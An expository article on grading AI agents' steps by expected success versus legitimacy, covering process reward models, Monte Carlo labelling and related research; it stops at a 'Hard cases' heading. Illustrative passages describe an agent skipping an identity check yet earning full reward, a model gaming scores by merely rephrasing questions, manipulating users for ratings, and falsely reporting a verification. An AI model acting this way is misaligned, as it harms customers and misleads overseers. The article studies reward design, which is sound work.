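# Grading an Agent's Steps by Expected Success or by Their Own Legitimacy

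## What it means to grade one step

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually a large language model connected to software tools, that carries out a task in a series of steps. A step might be writing a line of reasoning, looking up a record, calling a tool or sending a message. People who test or train agents can grade the result alone or grade each step. To grade a step, they have to decide whether a good step is one that helps the agent succeed or one that is sound and permitted in itself. Often a step meets both standards, but grading is difficult when it meets only one.

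Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to move a booking to March 7th. The airline's rules require the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything with a booking, but the agent skips this check. It opens the booking, quotes the correct fee, waits for the customer to agree and changes the date. The customer is in fact the passenger, so no one is harmed and the booking ends up as requested. What grade should the agent get for the step of changing the date?

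The case adapts an example from *Beyond Task Completion*, in which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes correctly but through a violation. An agent that did this would get full marks on the usual tests. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, the reward depends on the final contents of the database and on whether the agent's replies contained the required information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) concede in *τ-bench* that an agent can earn this reward without deserving it, for instance by processing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. They kept the reward because it is fast to compute and the tasks were already hard enough for the models of the time.

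A grader could reasonably give the step a high mark, because the change gave the customer what they wanted and skipping a question removed one chance for the conversation to go wrong. A grader could also reasonably fail the step outright, because the agent didn't know who was typing. The high mark depends on what happened after the step, while the fail depends only on what the agent knew when it acted.

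### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has exact terms for the forward-looking half of this disagreement. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, with everything in it that bears on what can happen next. For a model solving a mathematics problem, the state is the problem plus the lines written so far. For the booking agent it also includes the airline's database and, in the scheme of Cao and colleagues, a session record of whether the customer has proved their identity. An action $a$ is what the agent does next, which here means one step. The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks its next step, in practice the trained model, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks $a$ in state $s$. (Benchmark designers also call a company's written rules its "policy", which is a different thing.)

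A trajectory is the whole sequence $(s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$ from the task to the final result. If each step earns a reward $r(s_h, a_h)$, the return is the sum of these rewards over the trajectory:

$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h).$$

An outcome reward is the special case in which every step earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Three further quantities describe prospects. The value $V(s)$ is the return that the policy can expect from state $s$ onward. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference:

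$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

When the outcome reward is 1 or 0, $V(s)$ is the probability that the policy succeeds from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability once it has taken step $a$. Suppose a model reaches the right answer from a half-finished solution six times in ten, and nine times in ten once it has written a particular next line. That line has an action value of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.3. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the steps the policy might take, weighted by how often it takes them, so the advantages average to zero under the same weighting. A good line therefore has an advantage near zero if the policy would nearly always have written something equally good.

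An action value depends on both the step and the policy that continues from it. If a stronger solver takes over the half-finished solution, the same line gets a higher $Q$. The missing identity check, by contrast, is a violation whoever finishes the conversation, because whether the customer had proved their identity is a fact about the state in which the agent acted. $V$, $Q$ and $A$ reflect that violation only if the reward accounts for it.

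### Why anyone wanted feedback on steps

Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result, and process supervision is feedback on each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the two formally. Under outcome supervision, a learner sees every step of a trajectory and the result, but is not told whether any particular step was correct. Process supervision also labels each step 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. These labels take a lot of work to produce, because an expert has to read every step or a formal verifier has to check every inference.

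One reason to collect step-level labels is credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result. A wrong final answer shows that something went wrong, but not where. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most of a model's solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so marking another one wrong adds little information. A step-level label shows where the first mistake is and confirms that the steps before it were fine.

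The other reason is that a solution can contain a false statement and still end on the correct number, and a grader who checks only the number will reward the false statement too. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) warns more generally that outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process", meaning one that people would not endorse if they looked at it.

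These two reasons call for different standards, though they usually appear together as if one would serve both. Credit assignment means finding what raised or lowered the chance of success, and the advantage fully measures this. A hidden error is one that did not spoil the result, so its advantage may be zero or even positive. Catching it requires a standard for steps that does not depend on the result at all.

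*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares a learner that sees the reward for every step with one that sees only the total. It proves that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from totals is statistically no harder, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The result depends on the total being the sum of the step rewards, so that every step's reward contributes to it. The booking case doesn't meet this condition. The database looks the same with or without the identity check, so no number of totals based on it would teach a learner that the check mattered.

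### The first comparison

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind drew attention to this distinction in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and measured two kinds of failure separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems on which human annotators find at least one wrong step in the reasoning. Trace error excludes wrong answers because checking the number is enough to filter those out.

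The sharpest contrast is between two training methods. For the outcome-based method, the researchers started with a model prompted with five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the ones that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For the process-based method, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, both models answered by majority vote over 96 attempts.

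| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human step-by-step solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two methods were almost equally accurate on final answers, and the outcome method needed only a few tokens of human-supplied label per question, while imitation needed hundreds. But the model trained on answers alone reasoned markedly worse, with a trace error of 19.8% against 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. These trace figures are noisy, since they come from 200 problems per model and depend on how annotator disagreements are counted. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators had to object and rises to 31.7% if one objection was enough, while the 11.4% ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. Still, the outcome-trained model also had the higher trace error when a separate reward model picked the best of each model's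 solutions.

One of the model's solutions is to a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly calculates six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer, 12. Nothing in its training discouraged that false statement.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score another model's work. One was trained to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched the actual outcomes only 77% of the time, but 85% of the time they matched human labels of whether the steps so far were correct. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer to check it. So in school arithmetic, a score meant to track success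 also tracked soundness quite well.

They warn against expecting this elsewhere. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also pushes a learner towards right steps. In other domains bad conduct can help. Their example is an assistant that gets better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. The booking agent is in a similar position, because the airline's database looks no worse when the agent skips the identity check.

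Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison the next year with models based on GPT-4, harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels on single steps. This time process supervision did better on answers too. When choosing among many candidate solutions, their process-supervised model picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems, clearly more than their outcome-supervised model did. They attributed the difference from 2022 mostly to scale, since in their own data a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

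### One name for two quantities

The 2022 terms were fairly distinct. An outcome-supervised reward model predicted, at each step, whether the solution would eventually succeed. A process-supervised reward model, soon shortened to process reward model or PRM, predicted whether the steps so far were correct. The two still overlapped somewhat, because annotators marked the first major mistake and were told to count as a mistake any step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution, which is partly a judgement about the future.

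The term "process reward model" then changed meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted step labels without paying people to write them, so in *Math-Shepherd* they defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimated it by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. They called the result a process reward model. It scores every step, but the score estimates the chance of success, which in the earlier terminology was what an outcome-supervised model predicted.

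Both meanings are still in use. In a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues note that some of the literature defines PRMs as models that behave like value functions and estimate whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer, whereas their own definition concerns the correctness of steps. Two other papers from the same spring differ in the same way. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the process reward is the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a PRM estimates the probability that the steps so far contain a logical error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both meanings, describing a PRM as an estimate of whether a step is "useful or correct".

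Under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a solution that goes wrong stays wrong because the error carries over to every later step, whereas its chance of success can fall and then recover. The mask solution, for example, counts as faulty from the sentence about two days in a day onward, yet it is close to certain to end on 12 because the correct multiplication is already on the page.

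*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the name PRM for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and calling models that predict eventual success value models. It adds that training a PRM on labels from sampled completions builds a value model into it. *DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives one model two outputs, "correctness" for the steps already taken and "potential" for reaching a correct answer, and multiplies them into a single reward. Neither usage has become standard, so anyone who downloads a process reward model still has to find out how its training data was labelled to know what its scores mean.

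An expected-success score for a step is the estimated chance that the trajectory succeeds after it, which is what $Q(s,a)$ expresses under an outcome reward. A legitimacy score depends on whether the step meets a stated standard, given what was known at the time, and ignores what follows. When the booking agent changes the date for a customer it has not identified, the step scores high on expected success because it will very probably work, but it scores low on legitimacy because the agent should not make the change without identifying the customer.

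## Scoring a step by its chance of leading to success

When only the final answer earns a reward, the expected-success score of a step has an exact definition. Take a problem $x$, the steps $a_1, \ldots, a_t$ written so far, and a policy $\pi$ that will write the rest. The score of step $a_t$ is

$$q_t^{\pi} = \Pr(\text{the final answer is correct} \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_t, \pi).$$

This is the action value $Q(s_t, a_t)$ with the completing policy made explicit. Anyone who has the policy and knows the correct answer can estimate it by running the policy from that step many times and counting how often it succeeds.

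### Counting successful rollouts

This procedure is a case of Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling. The labeller cuts a solution after step $t$, gives everything before the cut to a model called the completer, and samples $K$ rollouts. Rollout $k$ ends in some answer $z_k$, which the labeller compares with the known answer $z^*$. Wang and colleagues defined two labels in *Math-Shepherd*. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed:

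$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[z_k = z^*].$$

The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k} \; \mathbb{1}[z_k = z^*].$$

A reward model then learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far. Once trained, it can score new steps without rollouts or a known answer.

Suppose a baker bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? The answer is 6, but a model writes a four-step solution that ends on 4. A labeller samples eight rollouts after each step, with these (invented) results:

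| Step | Rollouts that reach 6 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply 4 by 12 to get the number of rolls. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. 4 × 12 = 42. | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 3. 42 − 30 = 12 rolls are left. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so the answer is 4 bags. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 is false, but three rollouts still succeed after it because the completer goes back, writes that 4 × 12 is 48 and continues from there. One rollout does the same after step 3. After step 4, the answer is already written, so every rollout returns it.

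The hard labels mark the false step as correct and place the error two steps too late. The soft labels drop from 0.875 to 0.375 at the false step. But a score of 0.375 doesn't by itself show that a step is wrong, since a correct first step on a hard problem could easily score lower.

### Labels without annotators

Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder collection from competitions. For each of 500 MATH problems, they then had their reward model pick the best of 256 solutions written by a 67-billion-parameter model. Its picks were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote and 45.3% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

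With another solver, the automatic labels worked better than the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, and to the human annotators having marked solutions by GPT-4 rather than by the open models in the test. The result therefore doesn't mean that the rollouts judged steps better than people did.

Eight rollouts per step add up to 80 for a ten-step solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find only the first error in a failed solution. It splits the solution in the middle and samples rollouts from there. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; if none does, it searches the first. The number of splits grows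 with the logarithm of the solution's length. OmegaPRM also stores all its rollouts in a tree for reuse and prioritizes failures that start from a position where success seemed likely.

OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels with the same amount of computation that the step-by-step method used to produce 200,000. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 1.5 million of them and used it to raise a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions per problem and voting on the answer, which reached 67.2% without the reward model.

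Binary search relies on the hard label, so it makes the same mistake. On the baker's problem, it would cut after step 2, find three successes, treat the first half as correct, and eventually identify step 4 as the error.

Some newer methods don't use rollouts. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how much a step raises a model's own probability for the correct answer compared with several wrong ones. Labeling steps this way took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than running eight rollouts per step, and reward models trained on the labels did at least as well. The method still needs a known correct answer, as do Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement rules out open-ended tasks.

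### Whose future the score estimates

Suppose a stronger completer takes over the baker's problem after step 2 and corrects the multiplication in seven of eight rollouts. The soft label of "4 × 12 = 42" rises from 0.375 to 0.875, the same as that of the correct step before it, even though the step itself is unchanged. A weaker completer can lower a correct step's label by making mistakes in later steps.

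Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and should not depend on which model finishes it. They labelled the same steps with seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family. The hard labels agreed with human ones 61% to about 67% of the time, depending on the completer, and a 32-billion-parameter completer did slightly worse than specialised mathematics models with 1.5 billion.

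Wang and colleagues had found the reverse in 2023, when larger completers came closer to human labels on 160 GSM8K steps. Both findings make sense if a completer can mislabel steps in two ways. On easy problems, a weak completer errs mostly by failing to reach the right answer from good steps, so a stronger completer helps. But a stronger completer also reaches the right answer from more bad steps, which makes the labels too generous.

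Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared labels from four completers with human annotations of 3,400 solutions and found both kinds of failure. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from questions the completer could seldom solve. With the more capable Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from questions the completer usually solved.

The choice of completer matters even to someone who cares only about success. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write $\pi_1$ for the model whose rollouts supplied the labels, $\pi_2$ for the model now solving problems, and $r_t$ for the reward model's score. The error of the score is then

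$$r_t - q_t^{\pi_2} = \left(r_t - q_t^{\pi_1}\right) + \left(q_t^{\pi_1} - q_t^{\pi_2}\right).$$

Better training shrinks $r_t - q_t^{\pi_1}$, the reward model's error about the completer it learned from, but it can't reduce $q_t^{\pi_1} - q_t^{\pi_2}$, the gap between the two models' actual chances of success. When Qiao and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution 16 times, the reward model's scores were systematically too high, and more so on unfamiliar problems.

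Overestimates like these cost accuracy when a system uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, work with a rule that picks enough samples to include at least one correct answer with probability $C$:

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With $C = 0.99$ and a true $p$ of 0.3, the rule calls for 13 attempts. If the reward model reports 0.6, the system stops after 6, and its real chance of having found a correct answer is about 88%.

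Ma and colleagues correct the scores by comparing them with fresh rollouts from the model in use. Qiao and colleagues train several reward models and give more weight to the lower predictions. Both methods still score steps by expected success, but they correct for the mismatch between the model whose success was estimated and the model in use.

### Noise in the count and error in the target

A soft label from eight rollouts is also imprecise. Its standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$, where $q$ is the step's true success chance and $K$ is the number of rollouts, so a step with a true success chance of one half gets a label that is typically off by 0.18. Four times as many rollouts would halve that error. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, point out that $K$ rollouts can produce only $K+1$ different labels and that the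 noise is worst for success chances near one half. They train the reward model to predict a probability distribution over the possible success counts, which improved results by one or two points.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* takes a similar approach. Its reward model learns from the count itself, say 11 successes out of 16, and outputs both a chance of success and a measure of how reliable that estimate is. Across four underlying models, this improved the choice among 16 solutions by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average. A search procedure that stopped once its leading candidate was reliably ahead used up to a third fewer tokens.

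These two papers address sampling noise, which more rollouts would also reduce, though they would take more compute. More rollouts can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. A million rollouts from step 2 of the baker's problem would show that this completer recovers from the false multiplication about 37.5% of the time, if that is its true rate, but they wouldn't bring the label any closer to "false".

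More rollouts make the hard label worse. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability $q$, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is $1 - (1-q)^K$. For a wrong step that the completer recovers from one time in twenty, this chance is 34% with eight rollouts and 96% with 64. Wang and colleagues found that their hard labels matched their own annotations for 86% of steps at $K = 4$, and that agreement fell as $K$ grew. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps marked good because of a few lucky rollouts affect training like wrong steps with flipped labels.

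Soft labels avoid this, though how much they help depends on how the reward model is used. Luo and colleagues found that a reward model trained on soft labels classified single steps correctly 70.1% of the time, against 63.3% with hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no real difference between the two kinds of label when the model chose among whole solutions.

Ding and colleagues try to correct the target by dividing the soft label by the completer's success rate on the bare question, so that strong and weak completers give more similar labels. They do this only for steps close to the first one with no successes, and earlier steps keep their hard label. If the completer solves the baker's problem from scratch seven times in eight, the four labels become 1, 0.43, 0.14 and 0. With this and other changes, the F1 score for finding the first error in a solution rose from 19.9 to 59.1 for a reward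 model trained on the rollouts of a 1.5-billion-parameter completer. F1 here balances catching errors against clearing correct solutions.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio in its method, *EpicPRM*, which marks a step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. Step 2 of the baker's problem, with a ratio of 0.43, would be marked wrong. Sun, Du and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at 1,000 human-labeled steps, where some wrong steps still led to successful rollouts. To reduce noise, EpicPRM averages over two completers and keeps sampling on a hard problem until at least ten rollouts succeed.

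Xie and colleagues go further and have a language model read the rollouts. A rollout that succeeds by revising the step in question counts as a failure for that step. All three successes after "4 × 12 = 42" would then count as failures, and the label would be 0. This filter improved agreement with human labels for all seven completers, in one case from 61% to 71%. It doesn't help when the completer makes a mistake after a correct step, because a failed rollout doesn't show which step caused the failure. For those cases, Xie and colleagues let the reward model's predictions override labels that differ strongly from them, over several rounds of training.

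Dividing by the completer's strength rescales the label, but it is still a count of successes. Reading the rollouts to see whether the completer retracts a step adds a judgement of the step itself, so the label is no longer purely an expected-success score.

### Progress and the search for good solutions

A forecast of success has its clearest use in search. In beam search, a system extends each of a few partial solutions in several ways, scores the results and keeps the best few. The obvious score seems to be the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

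Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Rewarding Progress* that action value is a flawed score because it combines the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. If one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises a weaker solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50, a search that ranks by action value picks the first step, which did harm. The paper proposes rewarding progress instead, measured by a step's advantage. Adding a line to a text has only one possible result, so a step's advantage is its action value minus that of the step before. In the baker's problem, if the completer solves the bare question seven times in eight, the four steps score 0, −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, with the largest loss at the false multiplication.

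Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, the prover $\mu$, and add it to the action value of the model they want to improve:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

The method needs a separate prover because, in training, a model's own advantages add no information beyond the outcome reward. The prover must also have the right strength. One convenient prover is the same model with $K$ attempts and a perfect checker, which succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^K$, where $q$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time from one step and 30% from another. With four attempts the chances are 34% and 76%, so the prover separates the steps better than a single attempt does. With 32 attempts they are 97% and nearly 100%, so the difference almost disappears. In the experiments, four attempts worked best, and a 27-billion-parameter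 model got better guidance from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from itself.

Beam search with these scores, which Setlur and colleagues call process advantage verifiers, was over 8% more accurate than sampling whole solutions and ranking them with an outcome reward model, and used 1.5 to 5 times less computation. Training with the scores as a reward reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples.

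Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward should help a model reach the answer rather than measure whether each step is correct, because the model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. This is persuasive for competition problems, where nobody uses the working once the answer is known, but less so when people rely on the working or when a step has effects of its own. Forecasts of success can also give high scores to steps that contribute nothing. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on the action values of a strong prover, it learned to do nothing but rephrase the question, which scored well because the prover could solve the problem from there.

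In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) instead try to derive the order of action values from correctness. They prove that, for an ideal policy, values rise with each further correct step and fall with each further wrong one, with a wide gap between the two groups. A reward model trained to reproduce this order picked correct solutions to 51.4% of MATH problems, compared with 39.8% for one that classified each step separately.

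The proof assumes that the policy is much more likely to follow a correct step with another correct one, and more likely to succeed from a correct position than from a wrong one. Between two correct steps, the chance of success rises by the probability that the policy would have made an error in between, multiplied by how much such an error would have lowered its chance of success. If the policy repairs nearly every error, that reduction is close to zero and the values no longer separate right steps from wrong ones.

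### Credit over long tasks

An agent that fails after thirty actions gets one zero from an outcome reward. A common training method, GRPO, compares several complete attempts at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), rollouts from intermediate states allow unbiased estimates for each token without a separate value model. These estimates can be very noisy. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a step's credit when randomness in later actions and the environment explains most of the variation in the return that follows the step.

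A value model can forecast success better when it sees other attempts at the same problem. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives the model a set of these attempts with their results. The model's prediction loss falls as a power of the number of attempts, with an exponent of about −0.16, so doubling the attempts cuts the loss by roughly a tenth.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, apply expected-success scores to agents and give a reason for preferring them there. An agent's actions, they argue, have no clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press "back" and lose almost nothing. So their reward model learns an action's "promise", which is its action value, and its "progress", which is its advantage, with a weight $\beta$ to balance the two:

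$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Q + \beta \mathcal{L}_A.$$

To use fewer rollouts, they estimate each action's value from the reward model's own scores for later steps in the same trajectory, combined with the final result. They tested the reward model on WebShop, where agents look for products in a simulated online shop, and on two game-like environments, BabyAI and TextCraft. With a 3-billion-parameter agent and the widest search, performance on WebShop was 76.0, compared with 54.5 for a reward model that scored promise alone. On BabyAI, performance was similar, at 89.8 and 89.1 respectively.

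A wrong click in a shop can only be judged as better or worse than other actions, but some actions, such as the airline's identity check, have a clear standard.

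## Scoring a step by whether it is sound and permitted

To apply the airline's identity rule, a grader doesn't need to know how the conversation ended. The rule, the step and the record of what came before it are enough. A legitimacy score is any score that works this way. Let $h_t$ be the record at the moment the agent takes step $a_t$, including the task, the earlier steps and whatever its tools have returned, and let $S$ be the standard. Then

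$$\ell_t = S(h_t, a_t).$$

The formula contains no policy, because nobody has to finish the task to find the score.

The definition requires a grader to state the standard, use only evidence the agent had when it acted, and avoid hindsight. Stating the standard lets a second grader apply it and dispute the result. The limit on evidence excludes facts that were true but unknown to the agent. In the booking case, the customer was the passenger, but the agent had no sign of it. The ban on hindsight excludes later events, such as the customer's thanks. A quick test for hindsight is to delete everything after the step, grade the step again, and see whether the grade changes.

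### Validity, rules, authority and honesty

Reasoning steps are usually judged by their logical validity. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that some researchers count a step as valid only if earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. In mathematics, validity usually means that the calculation or deduction is correct. The survey treats groundedness and coherence as separate criteria. A step is grounded if it is true to the question and any documents supplied, and coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. For example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing explains where the 42 came from.

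A grader can judge one of these criteria well and another poorly. On one benchmark that Lee and Hockenmaier examined, a model built to compare pairs of sentences judged groundedness well but scored more than ten points below language-model judges on validity.

An agent must also comply with rules and have authority for what it does. The airline's identity rule applies whoever is asking, but authority depends on who gave the instruction. The April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source (OpenAI, 2025). Models should obey a developer unless a platform rule overrides the instruction, and users cannot override platform rules either. If the airline lets supervisors waive the change fee, the booking agent may waive it on a supervisor's instruction, but not on a customer's claim that a supervisor has agreed.

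Whether the agent tells the truth about what it did is another separate standard. If the agent skips the identity check and then tells the customer "I have verified your identity", a grader can find the lie by comparing the message with the log. Written reasoning is harder to check. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to assess reasoning for faithfulness as well as validity. In one common sense, reasoning is faithful if it shows how the model reached its answer. If a model remembers the answer to the baker's problem and then writes four correct lines leading to it, its reasoning is valid but unfaithful, and a grader can't tell this from the text alone.

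A step can meet all of these standards without contributing to the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier call that contribution the step's utility, and the expected-success score is one way to measure it. Efficiency is also separate from these standards. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, gives a redundant read as an example of a harmless step that deserves a neutral mark.

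### Labels from people

PRM800K, the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues used to train their process-supervised model, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. They marked it positive if it also made progress, and negative if it failed any of the basic requirements. The positive label therefore requires usefulness as well as legitimacy, and counting neutral steps as positive removes the usefulness requirement. Lightman and colleagues found that their model's choice among 1,860 solutions was right for 78.2% of problems when neutral counted as positive and 77.4% when it counted as negative, so the distinction made little difference on these problems.

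A correct step could still fail because it was too hard to check. The instructions gave labellers about 30 seconds to verify a statement and told them to reject anything that needed pencil and paper. The label therefore partly measures how well the solver explained the step.

Labellers also saw the correct final answer, which the solver had not seen. The researchers showed it to help labellers catch their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. The answer does little harm if labellers use it only to recheck a step. But the researchers deliberately picked solutions that looked convincing and ended wrong, and only 13% of solutions in the main phase ended correctly. A labeller who knew that a solution ended wrong also knew that it contained an error, and could look harder for one than they otherwise would have.

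### Judges, rubrics and mechanical checks

Human labels are expensive, so many graders are now language models. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, lists such judges among several automated sources of reward, along with fixed rules, knowledge bases and tools such as compilers. A judge may assess a whole solution, rate one step or look for the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues turn the search for the first error into a calculation. They put a "correct" mark after every step before position $j$ and an "incorrect" mark after step $j$, and add up how probable a language model finds those marks:

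$$J(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}.$$

The judge's verdict is the position with the highest total, and one extra option covers solutions that contain no error. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a reward model, without human labels, to maximise this score jointly over several solutions. It located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the judge working on one solution at a time.

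How far judges agree depends on what they have to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps of systems that search documents and answer questions from them. The model's labels matched the research team's for 84% of steps in a sample of 50 trajectories. Their agreement with a frontier model's labels, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and 0.12 on reasoning steps. For reasoning steps, the judge had to decide whether the text provided "new useful information". That criterion is vague and concerns usefulness, so the low kappa is weak evidence about whether models can agree on validity.

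A rubric scores each part of the standard separately. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a judge rate faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality from 1 to 5, so utility at least gets its own score. The judge's prompt also has a field for the reference answer, so the judge, like Lightman's labellers, can see an answer that the solver could not.

Rubrics written for a single problem can be more exact, but they can lead a grader to reject sound steps that don't follow the expected route. A rubric for the baker's problem might require the solver to find that there are 48 rolls. Another solver could reason that each tray fills 4 bags, so 4 trays fill 16, and the 30 rolls sold would have filled 10, leaving 6. Every step is valid, but the number 48 never appears. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to reward steps with judges and with rules that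 matched intermediate values. None gave a useful training signal, and the promising designs differed greatly between linear algebra and logical inference.

Mechanical checks don't need a judge. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation has a contract derived from its type signature, which declares what kind of input it accepts and what it returns. The paper contrasts this contract with a learned reward model because the contract is "checked rather than predicted". The check is certain only about what the contract covers. A type check on the booking system would reject a name where a date belongs, but it would accept a well-formed change for a customer nobody has identified.

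### A legal step with no future

Formal proof checkers come closest to a pure legitimacy score. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a step only if its logical rules allow it. Suppose someone wants to prove that 6 is odd or 6 is even. Proving either half is enough, so Lean lets the user choose to prove that 6 is odd. This step is legitimate, but it leaves no chance of success unless the user goes back, because no proof that 6 is odd exists.

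A proof can be incomplete even when all its steps are correct. *LeanSide* (2026) tests a system that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language by translating them into Lean. Of 137 proofs from its user studies, experts judged 56 fully correct and found at least one wrong step in 57. The other 24 contained only correct steps but didn't finish the argument.

The translation makes the check less reliable. The system reported an error in 11 of the 56 correct proofs and called another four incomplete. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a model on step labels from Lean, gives an example of a sound step that fails. The step relies on the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the Lean version names the library theorem in a form that the installed library doesn't accept. Lean rejects the line, and the step gets the label "theorem misapplication".

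Even a perfect translation wouldn't settle how much justification a step needs. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that isn't justified, while the human-labelled benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Over the course of training, the number of solutions that the LeanPRM verifier flagged at an earlier step than the human labels did rose from 158 to 379. Its developers suspect that the difference in convention explains this, but they haven't audited the flags to check. Lee and Hockenmaier found similar disagreement in science questions, where one dataset treats "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step and another treats it as unnecessary.

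### Hard cases

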